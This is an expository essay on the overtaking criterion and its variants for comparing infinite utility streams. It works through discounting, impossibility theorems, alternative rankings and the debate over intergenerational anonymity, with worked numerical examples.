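# The overtaking criterion for infinite utility streams and the objections to it

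## How the overtaking criterion compares infinite utility streams

The overtaking criterion is a rule for deciding which of two endless futures is better. Economists write such a future as a utility stream, a sequence u = (u1, u2, u3, ...) that lists the utility, or well-being, of each generation in order. One stream counts as better than another if, from some date on, its total utility up to each date is always higher. The criterion entered growth economics in 1965 as a way to judge saving plans without giving later generations less weight. Philosophers later adapted it to worlds with infinitely many people, times or places.

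Ordinary addition cannot rank the infinite streams (2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...). Every generation is better off in the first, but both sums are infinite. In *Infinite Utilitarianism* (2004), the economist Luc Lauwers and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne discuss the same case with people in place of generations. They defend the natural answer that a world where infinitely many people have two units of happiness each is better than one where the same people have one unit each. A utilitarian who ranks finite populations by total happiness needs a further rule to reach that answer.

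### Discounting and Ramsey's objection

Discounting is the usual remedy. It multiplies the utility of generation t by δ to the power t − 1, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1, and adds the results. If utilities are bounded, every total is finite. With δ = 0.9, the two streams above total 20 and 10, so the first ranks higher. Discounting also ranks every pair of bounded streams, which is why the economist Tjalling Koopmans turned to it, according to Gonçalo Fonseca's historical essay *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*. But it gives later generations less weight. At δ = 0.9, a unit of utility for the fiftieth generation counts less than 0.6% as much as a unit for the first.

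The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey objected to such weights in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the paper that founded the theory of optimal saving. He called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". His objection was that discounting makes a person's happiness count for less merely because it comes later. He still worked out the discounted case, using a rate at which enjoyment a century away counts for half as much as enjoyment now, and two centuries away for a quarter. Refusing to discount has large practical consequences. In Ramsey's illustrative figures, a family with an income of £500 a year ought to save about £300 of it.

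Ramsey avoided infinite totals by assuming a maximum obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he named Bliss, and looking for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. A plan that reaches Bliss after some finite time and stays there has a finite shortfall, even though its total utility is infinite. But Fonseca explains that a plan may approach Bliss too slowly for its total shortfall to be finite. For example, shortfalls of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero but add up to infinity. Another plan with twice those shortfalls is plainly worse, but its total shortfall is also infinite, so comparing totals can't rank the two plans.

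### Comparing growth plans directly

In 1965 growth theorists dropped the reference level and compared plans with each other. The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker introduced the criterion in *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon* (1965). Hiroshi Atsumi independently used similar methods in a two-sector model in a dissertation of the same year. The mathematician David Gale refined the approach in a 1967 paper on economies with many sectors, and he coined the name "overtaking criterion".

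Von Weizsäcker set out the reasons for the rule in his chapter of a volume on growth theory, König, Reichardt and von Weizsäcker (1966), *Beiträge zur Produktions- und Wachstumstheorie*. With a finite horizon, a planner can add up the utilities of each feasible plan, and under standard assumptions about technology some plan has the highest sum. With an infinite horizon, the sum usually has no limit. The planner then needs a definition of "optimal" before asking whether an optimal plan exists.

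One of his examples applies the new definition to an economy with a fixed technology and a population that grows at a steady rate g. If capital per head is x, output per head is f(x), and each person can consume f(x) − gx while capital per head stays constant. If the economy starts at the level of capital per head that maximizes this sustainable consumption, the only optimal plan under the overtaking criterion, which uses no discount rate, is to stay there for ever. A generation can consume more for a while by running capital down, but the existing stock limits the gain. If later generations never rebuild the stock, they consume less than the maximum in every period, and their accumulated losses eventually exceed the early gain. If they do rebuild it, they give up as much consumption as was gained, plus the output lost while the stock was low.

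The criterion compares running totals by subtracting one from the other. In 1964, A. Dasgupta had proposed using their ratio instead. Von Weizsäcker objected that the ratio depends on where the zero of the utility scale lies. For (2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...), the ratio is 2 at every date, which ranks the first stream higher. Subtracting 3 from every utility doesn't change who is better off than whom, but the streams become (−1, −1, −1, ...) and (−2, −2, −2, ...), and the ratio becomes 1/2, which reverses the ranking. The difference between the streams is one unit per generation on either scale. Lauwers and Vallentyne defend the underlying principle, under the name Zero Independence, that adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison should leave the ranking unchanged.

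### Three versions of the criterion

Two conditions express what the growth theorists wanted from an undiscounted ranking. Under strong Pareto, an efficiency condition, u is better than v if no generation is worse off in u and at least one is better off. Under finite anonymity, an equal-treatment condition, rearranging the utilities of finitely many generations leaves a stream equally good. Discounting satisfies strong Pareto (as long as δ is above zero) but violates finite anonymity, because it ranks (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 0, ...).

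To state the criterion exactly, let the running difference D_T be the sum of u_t − v_t from t = 1 to t = T. It measures how far u is ahead of v at date T, and it is negative when u is behind. Three versions of the rule are in use:

- Strict overtaking: u is better than v if D_T is positive at every date from some date on. The two are equally good if D_T is zero at every date from some date on.
- Finite-time catching-up: u is at least as good as v if D_T is zero or more at every date from some date on.
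- Limit catching-up: u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of D_T, as T grows without bound, is zero or more.

In the second and third versions, u is better than v when u is at least as good as v but v is not at least as good as u. If each is at least as good as the other, the streams are equally good.

In the third version, the lower limit is zero or more when, for any positive margin, however small, D_T stays above minus that margin from some date on. A stream may therefore remain behind for ever and still count as at least as good, provided that its deficit tends to zero. Under finite-time catching-up, such a stream does not count as at least as good.

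All three versions satisfy both conditions. If u is a Pareto improvement on v, D_T never falls, and it is positive from the first improved generation onwards. If u and v differ only by a swap between two generations, D_T returns to zero once both dates have passed and stays there. Finite-time catching-up preserves every ranking made by strict overtaking. Whenever finite-time catching-up ranks u at least as good as v, so does limit catching-up, although it can turn a strict preference into a tie.

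Papers use the names of these criteria inconsistently. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, call the finite-time version "overtaking" and credit it to von Weizsäcker. They call the limit version "catching-up" and credit it to Gale. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra, in *Utilitarianism for Infinite Utility Streams* (2007), use "catching-up" for the finite-time version. Lauwers and Vallentyne use "Catching-Up" for the limit version, but credit it to Atsumi and von Weizsäcker. In his chapter in König and colleagues, von Weizsäcker uses "overtaking criterion" for what is here called strict overtaking, and adds that his 1965 paper had introduced it only in a similar form. Two authors can therefore disagree about whether "overtaking" or "catching-up" has some property and both be right, because they mean different rules. The formula shows which rule an author means.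 The three longer names above follow the formulas, and "the overtaking family" covers all of them.

### Three worked tests

The first test compares (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) with (1, 3, 1, 1, ...). Strong Pareto cannot rank them, because the second generation is better off in the second stream and every other generation is better off in the first. The differences are 1, −1, 1, 1, ..., so their partial sums D_T are 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., which are positive from the third date on. All three versions therefore rank the first stream higher, weighing one generation's loss against the others' gains, as a utilitarian rule should.

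The versions come apart when the running difference keeps returning to zero. Compare (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) with (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Here D_T runs 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. Strict overtaking gives no ranking: D_T is not positive at every date from some date on, and it does not settle at zero either. Under finite-time catching-up the first stream is better, since D_T is never negative, while the reverse difference, −1, 0, −1, 0, ..., is negative at every odd date. Limit catching-up agrees, because the lower limit of D_T is 0 and that of the reverse difference is −1. Whether this ranking is acceptable is a matter of long dispute, since each stream contains infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros and only their order differs. (If the running difference swings between positive and negative values that do not die away, none of the three versions ranks the pair.)

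A third test uses streams with finite sums. Let u = (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) and let v = (0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), which is u delayed by one period. Both sum to 1. At each date T, the running total for u includes one more nonzero term than the total for v, and D_T equals that term, which is 1/2 at the first date, then 1/4, then 1/8. D_T is therefore always positive but shrinks towards zero. Stream u is better under strict overtaking and finite-time catching-up. The two are equally good under limit catching-up, because D_T and its negative both have a lower limit of zero.

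### Equal sums and the discounting objection

That last result is awkward for the first two versions. The reason for looking beyond addition was that infinite or undefined sums give no guidance, but here the sums are finite and equal. Lauwers and Vallentyne, like their opponents, accept as a basic principle that finite sums should decide the ranking wherever they exist. Jonsson and Voorneveld use a somewhat broader condition, Total Utility, which also covers streams with infinite sums as long as the differences between them add up to a finite number. Limit catching-up satisfies Total Utility, while finite-time catching-up and strict overtaking both violate it in this example.

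A defender of the first two versions can reply that u has delivered more utility than v however far ahead one looks, and that an evaluation of the infinite future ought to agree with evaluations of long finite ones. In 1970, William Brock based an early axiomatic case for the overtaking criterion on a similar idea. But the idea doesn't establish that u is better. Jonsson and Voorneveld state a weaker form of it, which requires only that u be *at least as good* as v if, for every n from some point on, u cut off at date n is better than v cut off at date n. Limit catching-up meets that requirement. Concluding that u is better requires treating a lead that vanishes as if it lasted. Because the totals are equal, u's lead at any date is the amount by which v's remaining utility exceeds u's, so preferring u for its lead means preferring to have the same utility sooner.

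Someone might accept that consequence. Getting utility sooner could serve as a harmless tie-breaker between streams of equal total, and anyone who discounts, at whatever rate, will also choose the undelayed stream in the third test. Basu and Mitra's sharper example removes this defence. Their streams are

x = (0, 5/8, 1/64, 1/512, ...)

y = (1/2, 0, 1/8, 1/64, ...)

where each term after the third is one eighth of the term before it. From the third generation on, x adds up to 1/56 and y to 1/7. With the first two generations included, both totals are 9/14.

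The running total of x minus that of y starts at −1/2. At the second date the difference is −1/2 + 5/8 = 1/8, at the third 1/64, and at the fourth 1/512, and it keeps shrinking by a factor of eight at each date. So x is ahead at every date from the second on. Therefore x strictly overtakes y, and finite-time catching-up also ranks x higher.

Discounting gives the opposite ranking at every discount factor below 1. A standard rearrangement, which Jonsson and Voorneveld use in their proofs, makes the reason visible. The discounted total of x minus that of y equals

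(1 − δ) × (D_1 + δD_2 + δ²D_3 + ...)

The discounted comparison therefore depends on the size and duration of the leads, as well as on which stream leads in the end. In this example y leads by 1/2 at the first date. All of x's later leads sum to 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + ... = 1/7, and discounting makes them smaller, so the bracket is negative for every δ between 0 and 1. The whole expression equals −(1 − δ)(8 − 3δ) / (2(8 − δ)). The advantage of y is about 0.037 at δ = 0.9 and about 0.0036 at δ = 0.99, and it approaches 0 as δ approaches 1.

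The strict preference for x therefore has very little support. Adding utilities impartially makes the two streams equal, and discounting at any constant positive rate favours y. A planner who started with a high discount rate and gradually lowered it towards zero would rank y above x at every step and regard them as equally good in the limit. The first two versions require a preference for x, which this planner would never have. The tie-breaker defence was that these versions merely favour earlier utility, but here they rank x above y, the stream that everyone with a constant positive discount rate would choose.

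Limit catching-up avoids the objection because it ignores leads that shrink to zero. D_T tends to zero, so the criterion ranks x and y as equally good, which agrees with their sums and with the limit as the discount rate falls to zero. More generally, Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that whenever limit catching-up makes one stream at least as good as another, so does limit-discounted utilitarianism, their name for the ranking that results when the discount factor tends to 1.

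Their theorem does not extend to strict preferences. One counterexample compares a stream that has a 1 at dates 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a 0 everywhere else, with the same stream delayed by one period. The running difference between their totals is 1 at those dates and 0 at all others. Limit catching-up ranks the undelayed stream higher, while limit-discounted utilitarianism ranks the two as equally good, because the ones become so rare that their long-run average is zero. This disagreement is much milder than the one over x and y, because both streams have infinite sums, so the strict preference does not favor one of two streams with equal finite totals. The undelayed stream also has the higher discounted total at every discount factor below 1.

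## Streams the criterion cannot rank

The three versions of the criterion disagree about leads that vanish, but a bigger problem is that there are many pairs of streams that none of them can rank.

Let u = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Postponing u by one period and giving the new first generation a utility c between 0 and 1 produces v = (c, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). This report calls u and v the postponed pair. The differences u_t − v_t are 1 − c, −1, 1, −1, ..., so the running difference D_T is 1 − c at every odd date and −c at every even date. When 0 < c < 1, neither stream stays ahead, and neither version of catching-up ranks them. Limit catching-up gives no ranking because the lower limit of D_T is −c and the lower limit of −D_T is c − 1, both of which are below zero. The two versions favour u at c = 0, which gives the alternating pair from the earlier test, and v at c = 1.

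The swings can also grow. Suppose u leads v by 1 for one period, trails by 1 for two, leads by 1 for four, trails by 1 for eight, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. Utilities of 0 and 1 are enough to build this "doubling pair." The blocks end at dates 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, where D_T equals 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 and −21. A planner who stopped counting at date 31 would prefer u by 11 units, and one who stopped at date 63 would prefer v by 21.

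The overtaking family ranks almost no pairs of random streams. If each generation's utility in both streams is drawn independently from the same distribution, D_T is a random walk without drift. With probability 1, it swings above and below zero forever, by amounts that grow without bound.

### Why a gap is not a tie

The objection is that a theory meant to guide choice gives no guidance here. Streams that the criterion fails to rank cannot all be counted as equally good. If they could, the objection would be mild, because a planner could pick either one and do no worse. But the criterion fails to rank u against v both at c = 0.4 and at c = 0.6. If u and v were equally good in both cases, the two versions of v would be as good as each other. Strong Pareto rules that out, because raising c from 0.4 to 0.6 benefits the first generation and makes no other generation worse off.

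A planner who treats unranked streams as ties can end up with a stream that the criterion ranks below the one she started with. If she starts with v at c = 0.6, she can swap it for u and then swap u for v at c = 0.4, because the criterion ranks neither pair. She could remember her first choice and refuse the second swap, but she would be adding that policy to the criterion herself.

### Which assumptions produce the rankings

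Basu and Mitra (2007) worked out how much of the criterion follows from modest axioms. They began with strong Pareto and finite anonymity, then added partial unit comparability, a restricted form of Lauwers and Vallentyne's Zero Independence. This third axiom applies to two streams that are identical from some date on. If one is at least as good as the other, it must remain so when the planner adds the same stream to both.

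Together the three axioms require a planner to rank streams that differ in only finitely many generations by their total utility over those generations. Compare (4, 0, ...) with (1, 3, ...), where the dots stand for the same later utilities in both. Subtracting 1 from the first generation's utility in each gives (3, 0, ...) and (0, 3, ...). These differ only by a swap, so they are equally good by finite anonymity, and the original streams are then equally good by partial unit comparability. The same argument applies whenever two streams differ in only two generations and have equal totals over them, and repeating it extends the result to any finite number of generations. Strong Pareto then covers the cases in which the totals differ.

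For infinite streams the result is a narrow relation. Under the Basu–Mitra relation, u is at least as good as v if there is some date by which u's total is at least as high as v's and after which no generation is worse off in u. A ranking satisfies the three axioms exactly when it preserves every ranking that this relation makes, as Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, reports. So the axioms alone can't support anything further. One of his examples shows how much they leave out:

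(0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, ...)

(0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, ...)

The Basu–Mitra relation cannot rank these streams, because every even-numbered generation is worse off in the first and every odd-numbered generation is worse off in the second. But the first stream's running total exceeds the second's by 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, and so on, so strict overtaking ranks the first stream higher.

Overtaking gets this extra power from a consistency axiom of the kind Brock used in 1970. Under this axiom, u is better than v if u cut off at date n is better than v cut off at n for every n from some point on. The other three axioms rank the cut-off streams by their totals, and consistency extends those rankings to the infinite streams. In the postponed pair, however, u has the larger total at every odd n and v at every even n, so there is no settled finite ranking to extend. Finite-time catching-up fails to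 rank two streams exactly when each has the larger total up to n for infinitely many n.

### No explicit rule is complete

Defenders of the criterion can answer that its rivals are incomplete too, at least if they keep strong Pareto and finite anonymity. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no complete ranking of streams with utilities between 0 and 1 satisfies those two axioms together with continuity. Continuity means, roughly, that small enough changes to everyone's utility leave a strict ranking unchanged. Continuity is the easiest of the three to give up. Lauwers calls it a rather technical condition and points out that its content depends on how one measures the distance between streams.

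Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings exist without Diamond's continuity condition. He started from the partial ranking that strong Pareto and finite anonymity require, and used a general theorem to extend it to all pairs of streams. That theorem depends on the axiom of choice, the principle of set theory that one can pick a member from each of infinitely many sets at once, even with no rule for picking.

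No function that assigns a number to each stream can represent Svensson's rankings. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that such a function cannot satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, whether or not it is continuous. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that such a function cannot preserve even the strict rankings that overtaking does make, as long as at least two utility levels are possible.

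Crespo and colleagues prove that no function can assign numbers to streams so that an overtaking stream always gets the higher number. List the fractions between 0 and 1 as q1, q2, q3 and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, build a stream in which generation n gets 1 if q_n is below r, and 0 otherwise. If s is larger than r, the stream for s has infinitely many extra ones and overtakes the stream for r. Crespo and colleagues also build a second stream for each r, which overtakes the first but is overtaken by the stream for every larger s. The function would have to give the second stream a higher number than the first, which leaves an interval between the two numbers for every r. These intervals would not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such function exists.

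A rule can guide choice without assigning numerical scores, just as a dictionary ranks words completely without scoring them. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) describes a complete ranking of this kind for streams of whole-number utilities (0, 1, 2, ...). It satisfies strong Pareto, and when two generations' interests conflict, it favours whichever is worse off in both streams. No numerical function represents the ranking, but anyone can apply it by finding the first relevant difference between two streams. However, it violates finite anonymity, since it ranks (1, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, ...).

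Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that no one can explicitly describe a complete ranking of streams with utilities between 0 and 1 that satisfies finite anonymity and a weak Pareto axiom, which demands a strict preference only when every generation gains. Nor can anyone prove that such a ranking exists using the ordinary axioms of set theory and the weaker choice principle that suffices for almost all of economics. Lauwers (2009, published in a journal in 2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, obtained a similar result when the only utilities are 0 and 1. His Pareto axiom demands a strict preference when infinitely many generations gain and none loses. In a later survey, Lauwers concludes that Svensson's existence proof "contributes almost nothing" to the question of how to order streams.

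The postponed pair partly shows why. One way to complete the overtaking criterion is to decide which sets of dates are decisive, meaning that a stream ahead on those dates counts as better. If a set is not decisive, the set of all remaining dates must be. Since u is ahead at the odd dates and v at the even ones, the planner must choose one of these two sets as decisive. Choosing the odd dates makes u better even when c = 0.99, and choosing the even dates makes v better even when c = 0.01. No ethical consideration favours odd dates over even ones. The planner must also make a compatible choice for every other way of dividing the dates in two. The axiom of choice guarantees that such a set of choices exists but does not specify any of them.

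Zame also claimed that any strict ranking which respects finite anonymity leaves almost all pairs without a strict preference. In *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) found a mistake in his proof and constructed a counterexample. Their ranking is complete, satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, and strictly ranks almost all pairs. Here "almost all" means that if every utility is drawn independently at random, the probability of drawing a pair that the ranking treats as equally good is zero.

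This doesn't supply a usable rule. Greinecker and Nielsen group together streams that are finite rearrangements of each other, order the groups by Pareto improvement where they can, and then extend the order to all groups with the same kind of theorem that Svensson used. A planner comparing the postponed pair would learn only that some such ranking puts one stream first, not which stream should come first. Zame's other theorems also remain valid. The faulty step holds whenever the set of pairs in which the first stream is strictly better and the set in which the second is strictly better are both measurable, meaning that each has a well-defined probability. Both sets are measurable for the overtaking family, but not for the new ranking.

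Given these results, a critic can't expect a complete, explicit rule to fully satisfy both Pareto and equal treatment. Someone who insists on completeness must weaken one of them, and Koopmans chose to weaken equal treatment. In his 1975 Nobel lecture, which Lauwers quotes, he called the impatience in a positive discount rate "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." But the results don't show that overtaking has to leave unranked all the pairs of streams that it does. Some of those pairs can be ranked without the axiom of choice.

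### Extending the criterion

Limit-discounted utilitarianism fills the gap in the postponed pair. It makes u at least as good as v if the discounted sum of their differences has a lower limit of zero or more as δ rises towards 1. For the postponed pair the discounted difference is

(1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + ...) − c = 1/(1 + δ) − c

which tends to 1/2 − c. So u is better if c is below 1/2, v is better if c is above 1/2, and the two are equally good at exactly 1/2. Averaging the running difference over time gives the same number, because D_T spends half its time at 1 − c and half at −c.

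Jonsson and Voorneveld defend this answer with a Compensation Principle, which says that postponing a stream by one period makes things neither better nor worse if the inserted generation receives the stream's long-run average utility. Together with strong Pareto and Zero Independence, which they call Additivity, this principle is enough to rank every pair of streams whose differences either have a finite sum or eventually repeat in a cycle.

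If some c makes (c, u) exactly as good as u = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), then c must be the average, 1/2. Putting the same generation in front of both streams shouldn't change their ranking, a condition called stationarity, which the overtaking family already satisfies. So (c, c, u) is as good as (c, u), and therefore as good as u. But (c, c, u) and u differ only in their first two generations, so they are equally good only if those generations have the same total utility in both streams, which means 2c = 1.

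The argument shows that if any level of compensation produces a tie, it must be 1/2, but it doesn't show that one does. Someone who thinks the postponed pair is incomparable can accept stationarity and deny that a neutral level of compensation exists. The case for the extension is that it makes the streams comparable while preserving finite anonymity and strong Pareto, and without favouring odd or even dates.

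Limit-discounted utilitarianism still leaves some pairs of streams unranked. In the doubling pair, the discounted difference swings between ever larger positive and negative values as δ approaches 1. Replacing δ by its square root roughly doubles the horizon that matters, which moves the weight along by one block and reverses the sign. Ranking can also fail without growing swings. Jonsson and Voorneveld take a stream with 0 at dates from k! to 2k! − 1, for every whole number k, and 1 at all other dates. They show, in effect, that limit-discounted utilitarianism cannot rank it against the same stream postponed with compensation r, if r is between 3/4 and 1. The running difference stays between −1 and 1, but its average does not converge.

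In *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, Nakamura (2026) keeps completeness and weakens Pareto instead. The Cesàro average of a stream is the limit of (u_1 + ... + u_T)/T as T grows, and the criterion prefers the stream with the higher average. Nakamura's Pareto axiom requires a strict preference only when every generation gains at least some fixed amount. He combines it with finite anonymity, continuity and two further conditions. Under the first, adding the same amount to a single generation's utility in both streams doesn't change their ranking. The second is a consistency axiom about how the streams rank after everything beyond date T is replaced with the average up to T. Among streams that have an average, only the Cesàro criterion satisfies all five axioms.

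The doubling pair falls outside that domain. If its utilities are 0 and 1, each stream's running average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. Nakamura shows that the same axioms permit complete rankings of all bounded streams, provided that these rankings agree with the average where it exists and never reverse finite-time catching-up. They may, however, turn its strict preferences into ties. Some of these rankings are explicit, such as ranking streams by the lower limit of their running averages, which makes the doubling pair a tie. An explicit ranking is compatible with Zame's theorem here only because the Pareto axiom is so weak. For example, (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) ties with (0, 0, 0, ...), although every generation is better off in the first stream.

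The Cesàro criterion achieves completeness, but it has a serious flaw: it ignores changes that affect only finitely many generations. It ranks the two streams in the postponed pair as equal at every c, including c = 1,000,000, because one generation can't change an infinite average. For the same reason, misery for the next thousand generations would count for nothing if everyone after them were unaffected. The overtaking criterion ranks such cases correctly, despite its gaps.

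### Do the gaps matter for growth plans?

Economists designed the criterion to choose among saving plans, and its inability to rank some streams may matter little for that purpose. Basu and Mitra (2007) test this in the one-sector growth model, where a single good serves as both consumption and capital. Each generation inherits a stock k, produces f(k), and divides it between its own consumption and the next generation's stock. Output rises with capital at a diminishing rate, so that an extra unit of capital adds a very large amount of output when the stock is small but less than one unit when it is large. Utility also rises with consumption at a diminishing rate. Technology and population stay constant, and there is no uncertainty.

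A path is maximal if no feasible path from the same starting stock is better under the Basu–Mitra relation. In this model, a maximal path overtakes every other feasible path. This is surprising at first, because the relation is much narrower than overtaking and being maximal only means that no feasible path is better.

If a planner could rearrange consumption over a finite stretch, end with the same capital and raise total utility, the new path would be better under the narrow relation. Maximal paths therefore leave no such gain unused. Among the paths that pass this test, those with too much early consumption run out of capital and aren't feasible. If early consumption is too low, so much capital accumulates that somebody could consume part of it without making any later generation worse off, so the path isn't maximal. The remaining path approaches the capital stock with the highest sustainable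 consumption. Any other feasible path either keeps straying from that stock and falls behind without limit, or approaches it too and ends up with a lasting net loss of utility.

A concrete case makes the comparison visible. Let f(k) = 2√k and let utility be the logarithm of consumption. The maximal path saves half of output in every generation, and both capital and consumption tend to 1. A plan that saves only 40% gives the first three generations more. After N generations its lead in total utility is about

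0.446 × (1 − 1/2^N) − 0.041 × N

whatever the starting stock. The lead is still positive after ten generations, but from the eleventh on it is negative and keeps falling.

The question is unsettled when there are several capital goods. One path can then have more machines but fewer buildings than another, so paths no longer divide simply into those that save too much and those that save too little. Even with one capital good, the theorem covers only the choice of a best path from all feasible paths. A government choosing between two policies, neither of which is the best path, may still find that the criterion cannot rank them.

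## Why the order of generations changes the verdict

For some pairs of streams, the criterion reverses its ranking when the same utilities come in a different order. Lauwers and Vallentyne compare (1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, ...) with a stream of zeros. The running difference (1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, ...) is always positive, so all three versions of the criterion rank the first stream higher. If the same values come in the order (−1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, ...), every running difference is negative and the zeros rank higher. In a third order, with one 1, two −1s, four 1s, eight −1s and so on, the running difference swings between positive and negative, as it does for the doubling pair, and the criterion gives no ranking.

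These orders all contain the same values. Each has infinitely many 1s and infinitely many −1s, so the values in one order can be matched one-to-one with equal values in any other. The orders differ in how quickly the two values appear. In the first 300 generations, the value 1 appears 200 times in the first order and only 100 times in the second.

Finite anonymity doesn't prevent this. Rearranging finitely many generations leaves every running total after the last affected date unchanged, so only a rearrangement that moves infinitely many generations can reverse a ranking. In this example it must also move them further and further. The hundredth −1 moves from date 300 to date 149, and the hundredth 1 moves from date 149 to date 300. If no value moved by more than ten dates, at most ten 1s among the first T generations could be replaced by −1s. That would lower the running total by at most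 20, which the original lead eventually exceeds. The same argument applies to any other fixed limit on how far values can move.

### Impartiality and rearrangement

Critics conclude that overtaking is not impartial. They reason that impartiality forbids giving utility more or less weight because of its position in time, and that a rearrangement changes only positions, so a stream is exactly as good as any rearrangement of it, however many generations move. This principle is called full anonymity, and the whole overtaking family violates it.

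A defender of overtaking can hardly reject the first premise, which is Ramsey's reason for refusing to discount. But the conclusion conflicts with strong Pareto. Vallentyne gives a simple case in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001):

(1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

(1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

The second generation is better off in the first stream and nobody is worse off, so strong Pareto ranks the first stream higher. Yet each stream is a rearrangement of the other. The second becomes the first if its first 1 stays in place, the next 1 moves from date 3 to date 2, every later 1 moves two dates earlier, and every 0 moves two dates later. Full anonymity therefore makes the streams equally good. No ranking can satisfy both axioms, whether or not it uses running totals.

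Luc Van Liedekerke raised this conflict in a 1995 paper directed at Vallentyne, who had recommended an overtaking rule to utilitarians in 1993. Van Liedekerke argued that impartiality across infinitely many positions is incompatible with monotonicity, the principle that adding utility makes things better. Vallentyne had already accepted the incompatibility in *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality* (1994), and credited Van Liedekerke's then forthcoming paper for stating it.

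The economist Yew-Kwang Ng replied in *Infinite utility and Van Liedekerke's impossibility* (1995) that utilitarians don't need the stronger kind of impartiality. He distinguishes weak time-neutrality, which is finite anonymity, from strong time-neutrality, which covers infinitely many moves. Any finite number of swaps between generations leaves the total unchanged. But infinitely many changes of zero don't add up to a determinate amount, so the weak principle doesn't support the strong one.

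Vallentyne's two streams show how this can happen. Swapping the utilities of the second and third generations in (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) gives (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, ...). The third generation then swaps with the fifth, the fifth with the seventh, and so on. After every swap, the stream matches (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) except that one generation has a 0 in place of a 1. Each further swap moves that 0 to a later generation, and if the swaps never end, no generation is left with it. An infinite series of neutral swaps therefore leads to a Pareto improvement.

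Someone who favours full anonymity could object that these swaps lose a 0, while Vallentyne's rearrangement gives every 0 a new date. But both procedures lead to the same stream, in which the second generation is better off and no generation is worse off. In a finite population, a rearrangement that benefits one person must harm another. The second premise of the critics' argument is therefore false in the infinite case, because a rearrangement can change more than positions by making some generations better off without harming any others.

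Reordering a stream can even make every generation better off. Every generation has one more unit in (1, 2, 0, 3, −1, ...) than in (0, 1, −1, 2, −2, ...), but both streams contain each integer exactly once, so full anonymity counts the gain as no improvement. In 2000, Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero accepted a similar conclusion about a soccer team with infinitely many players, one at each integer level of talent. They held that training every player up by one level leaves the team no better, because the pattern of talent is the same.

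Lauwers and Vallentyne answer by arguing from principles Hamkins and Montero share. If every player on a team has talent 0, raising one player to 1 makes the team better, because its finite sum goes up. Raising all the others to 1 can't make the team worse, so a team of ones is better than a team of zeros. By Zero Independence, adding the same talents to both teams preserves the ranking. Adding the whole-number talents turns this into a comparison of the trained team with the untrained one, so the trained team is better. Hamkins and Montero can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting Zero Independence. Lauwers and Vallentyne admit that doing so is consistent, but it's odd for a utilitarian, since in finite cases a utilitarian ranking depends only on the differences between the two outcomes.

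A few economists have nevertheless kept full anonymity and weakened Pareto. Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim proposed a ranking that discounts utilities by rank instead of date, so that a generation counts for more the worse off it is. In *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, Lauwers (2011) responded by questioning whether full anonymity is appropriate for an endless succession of generations.

### The alternating pair

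Ng's reply shows that utilitarians can reject full anonymity, but it doesn't justify all the ways overtaking depends on order. The most disputed case is the alternating pair, u = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and v = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Both versions of catching-up rank u higher, although swapping each odd-numbered generation with the next one turns u into v. Moving each generation by one date is enough here because u's lead in total utility never exceeds 1.

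Strict overtaking doesn't rank this pair, but in a close variant, familiar from the comparison with the Basu–Mitra relation, it ranks the first stream higher:

(0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, ...)

(0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, ...)

Basu and Mitra (2007) object that the generations never reach a consensus on this ranking, because after any date infinitely many of them are better off in the stream that the criterion ranks lower. Their own relation avoids the problem by leaving such pairs unranked.

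Consensus is too strong a general requirement for a utilitarian. Suppose a policy gives one extra unit of utility to 999 of every 1,000 generations and takes one unit from the remaining generation. Infinitely many generations after any date would lose from it, but most utilitarians would still want to call it an improvement. The objection is stronger against the ranking of Basu and Mitra's own pair, where the gains and losses from the second generation on are equally large and equally frequent, so the ranking depends on the order in which they happen to come.

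### Fixed-step anonymity and its cost

In *Infinite utility* (1997), Lauwers proposed fixed-step anonymity, an axiom stronger than finite anonymity but weaker than full anonymity. It divides the dates into consecutive blocks of equal length and treats two streams as equally good if one can be turned into the other by rearranging utilities within the blocks. With blocks of two, u and v are equally good. Unlike full anonymity, the axiom is compatible with strong Pareto, and Lauwers constructed a ranking that satisfies both.

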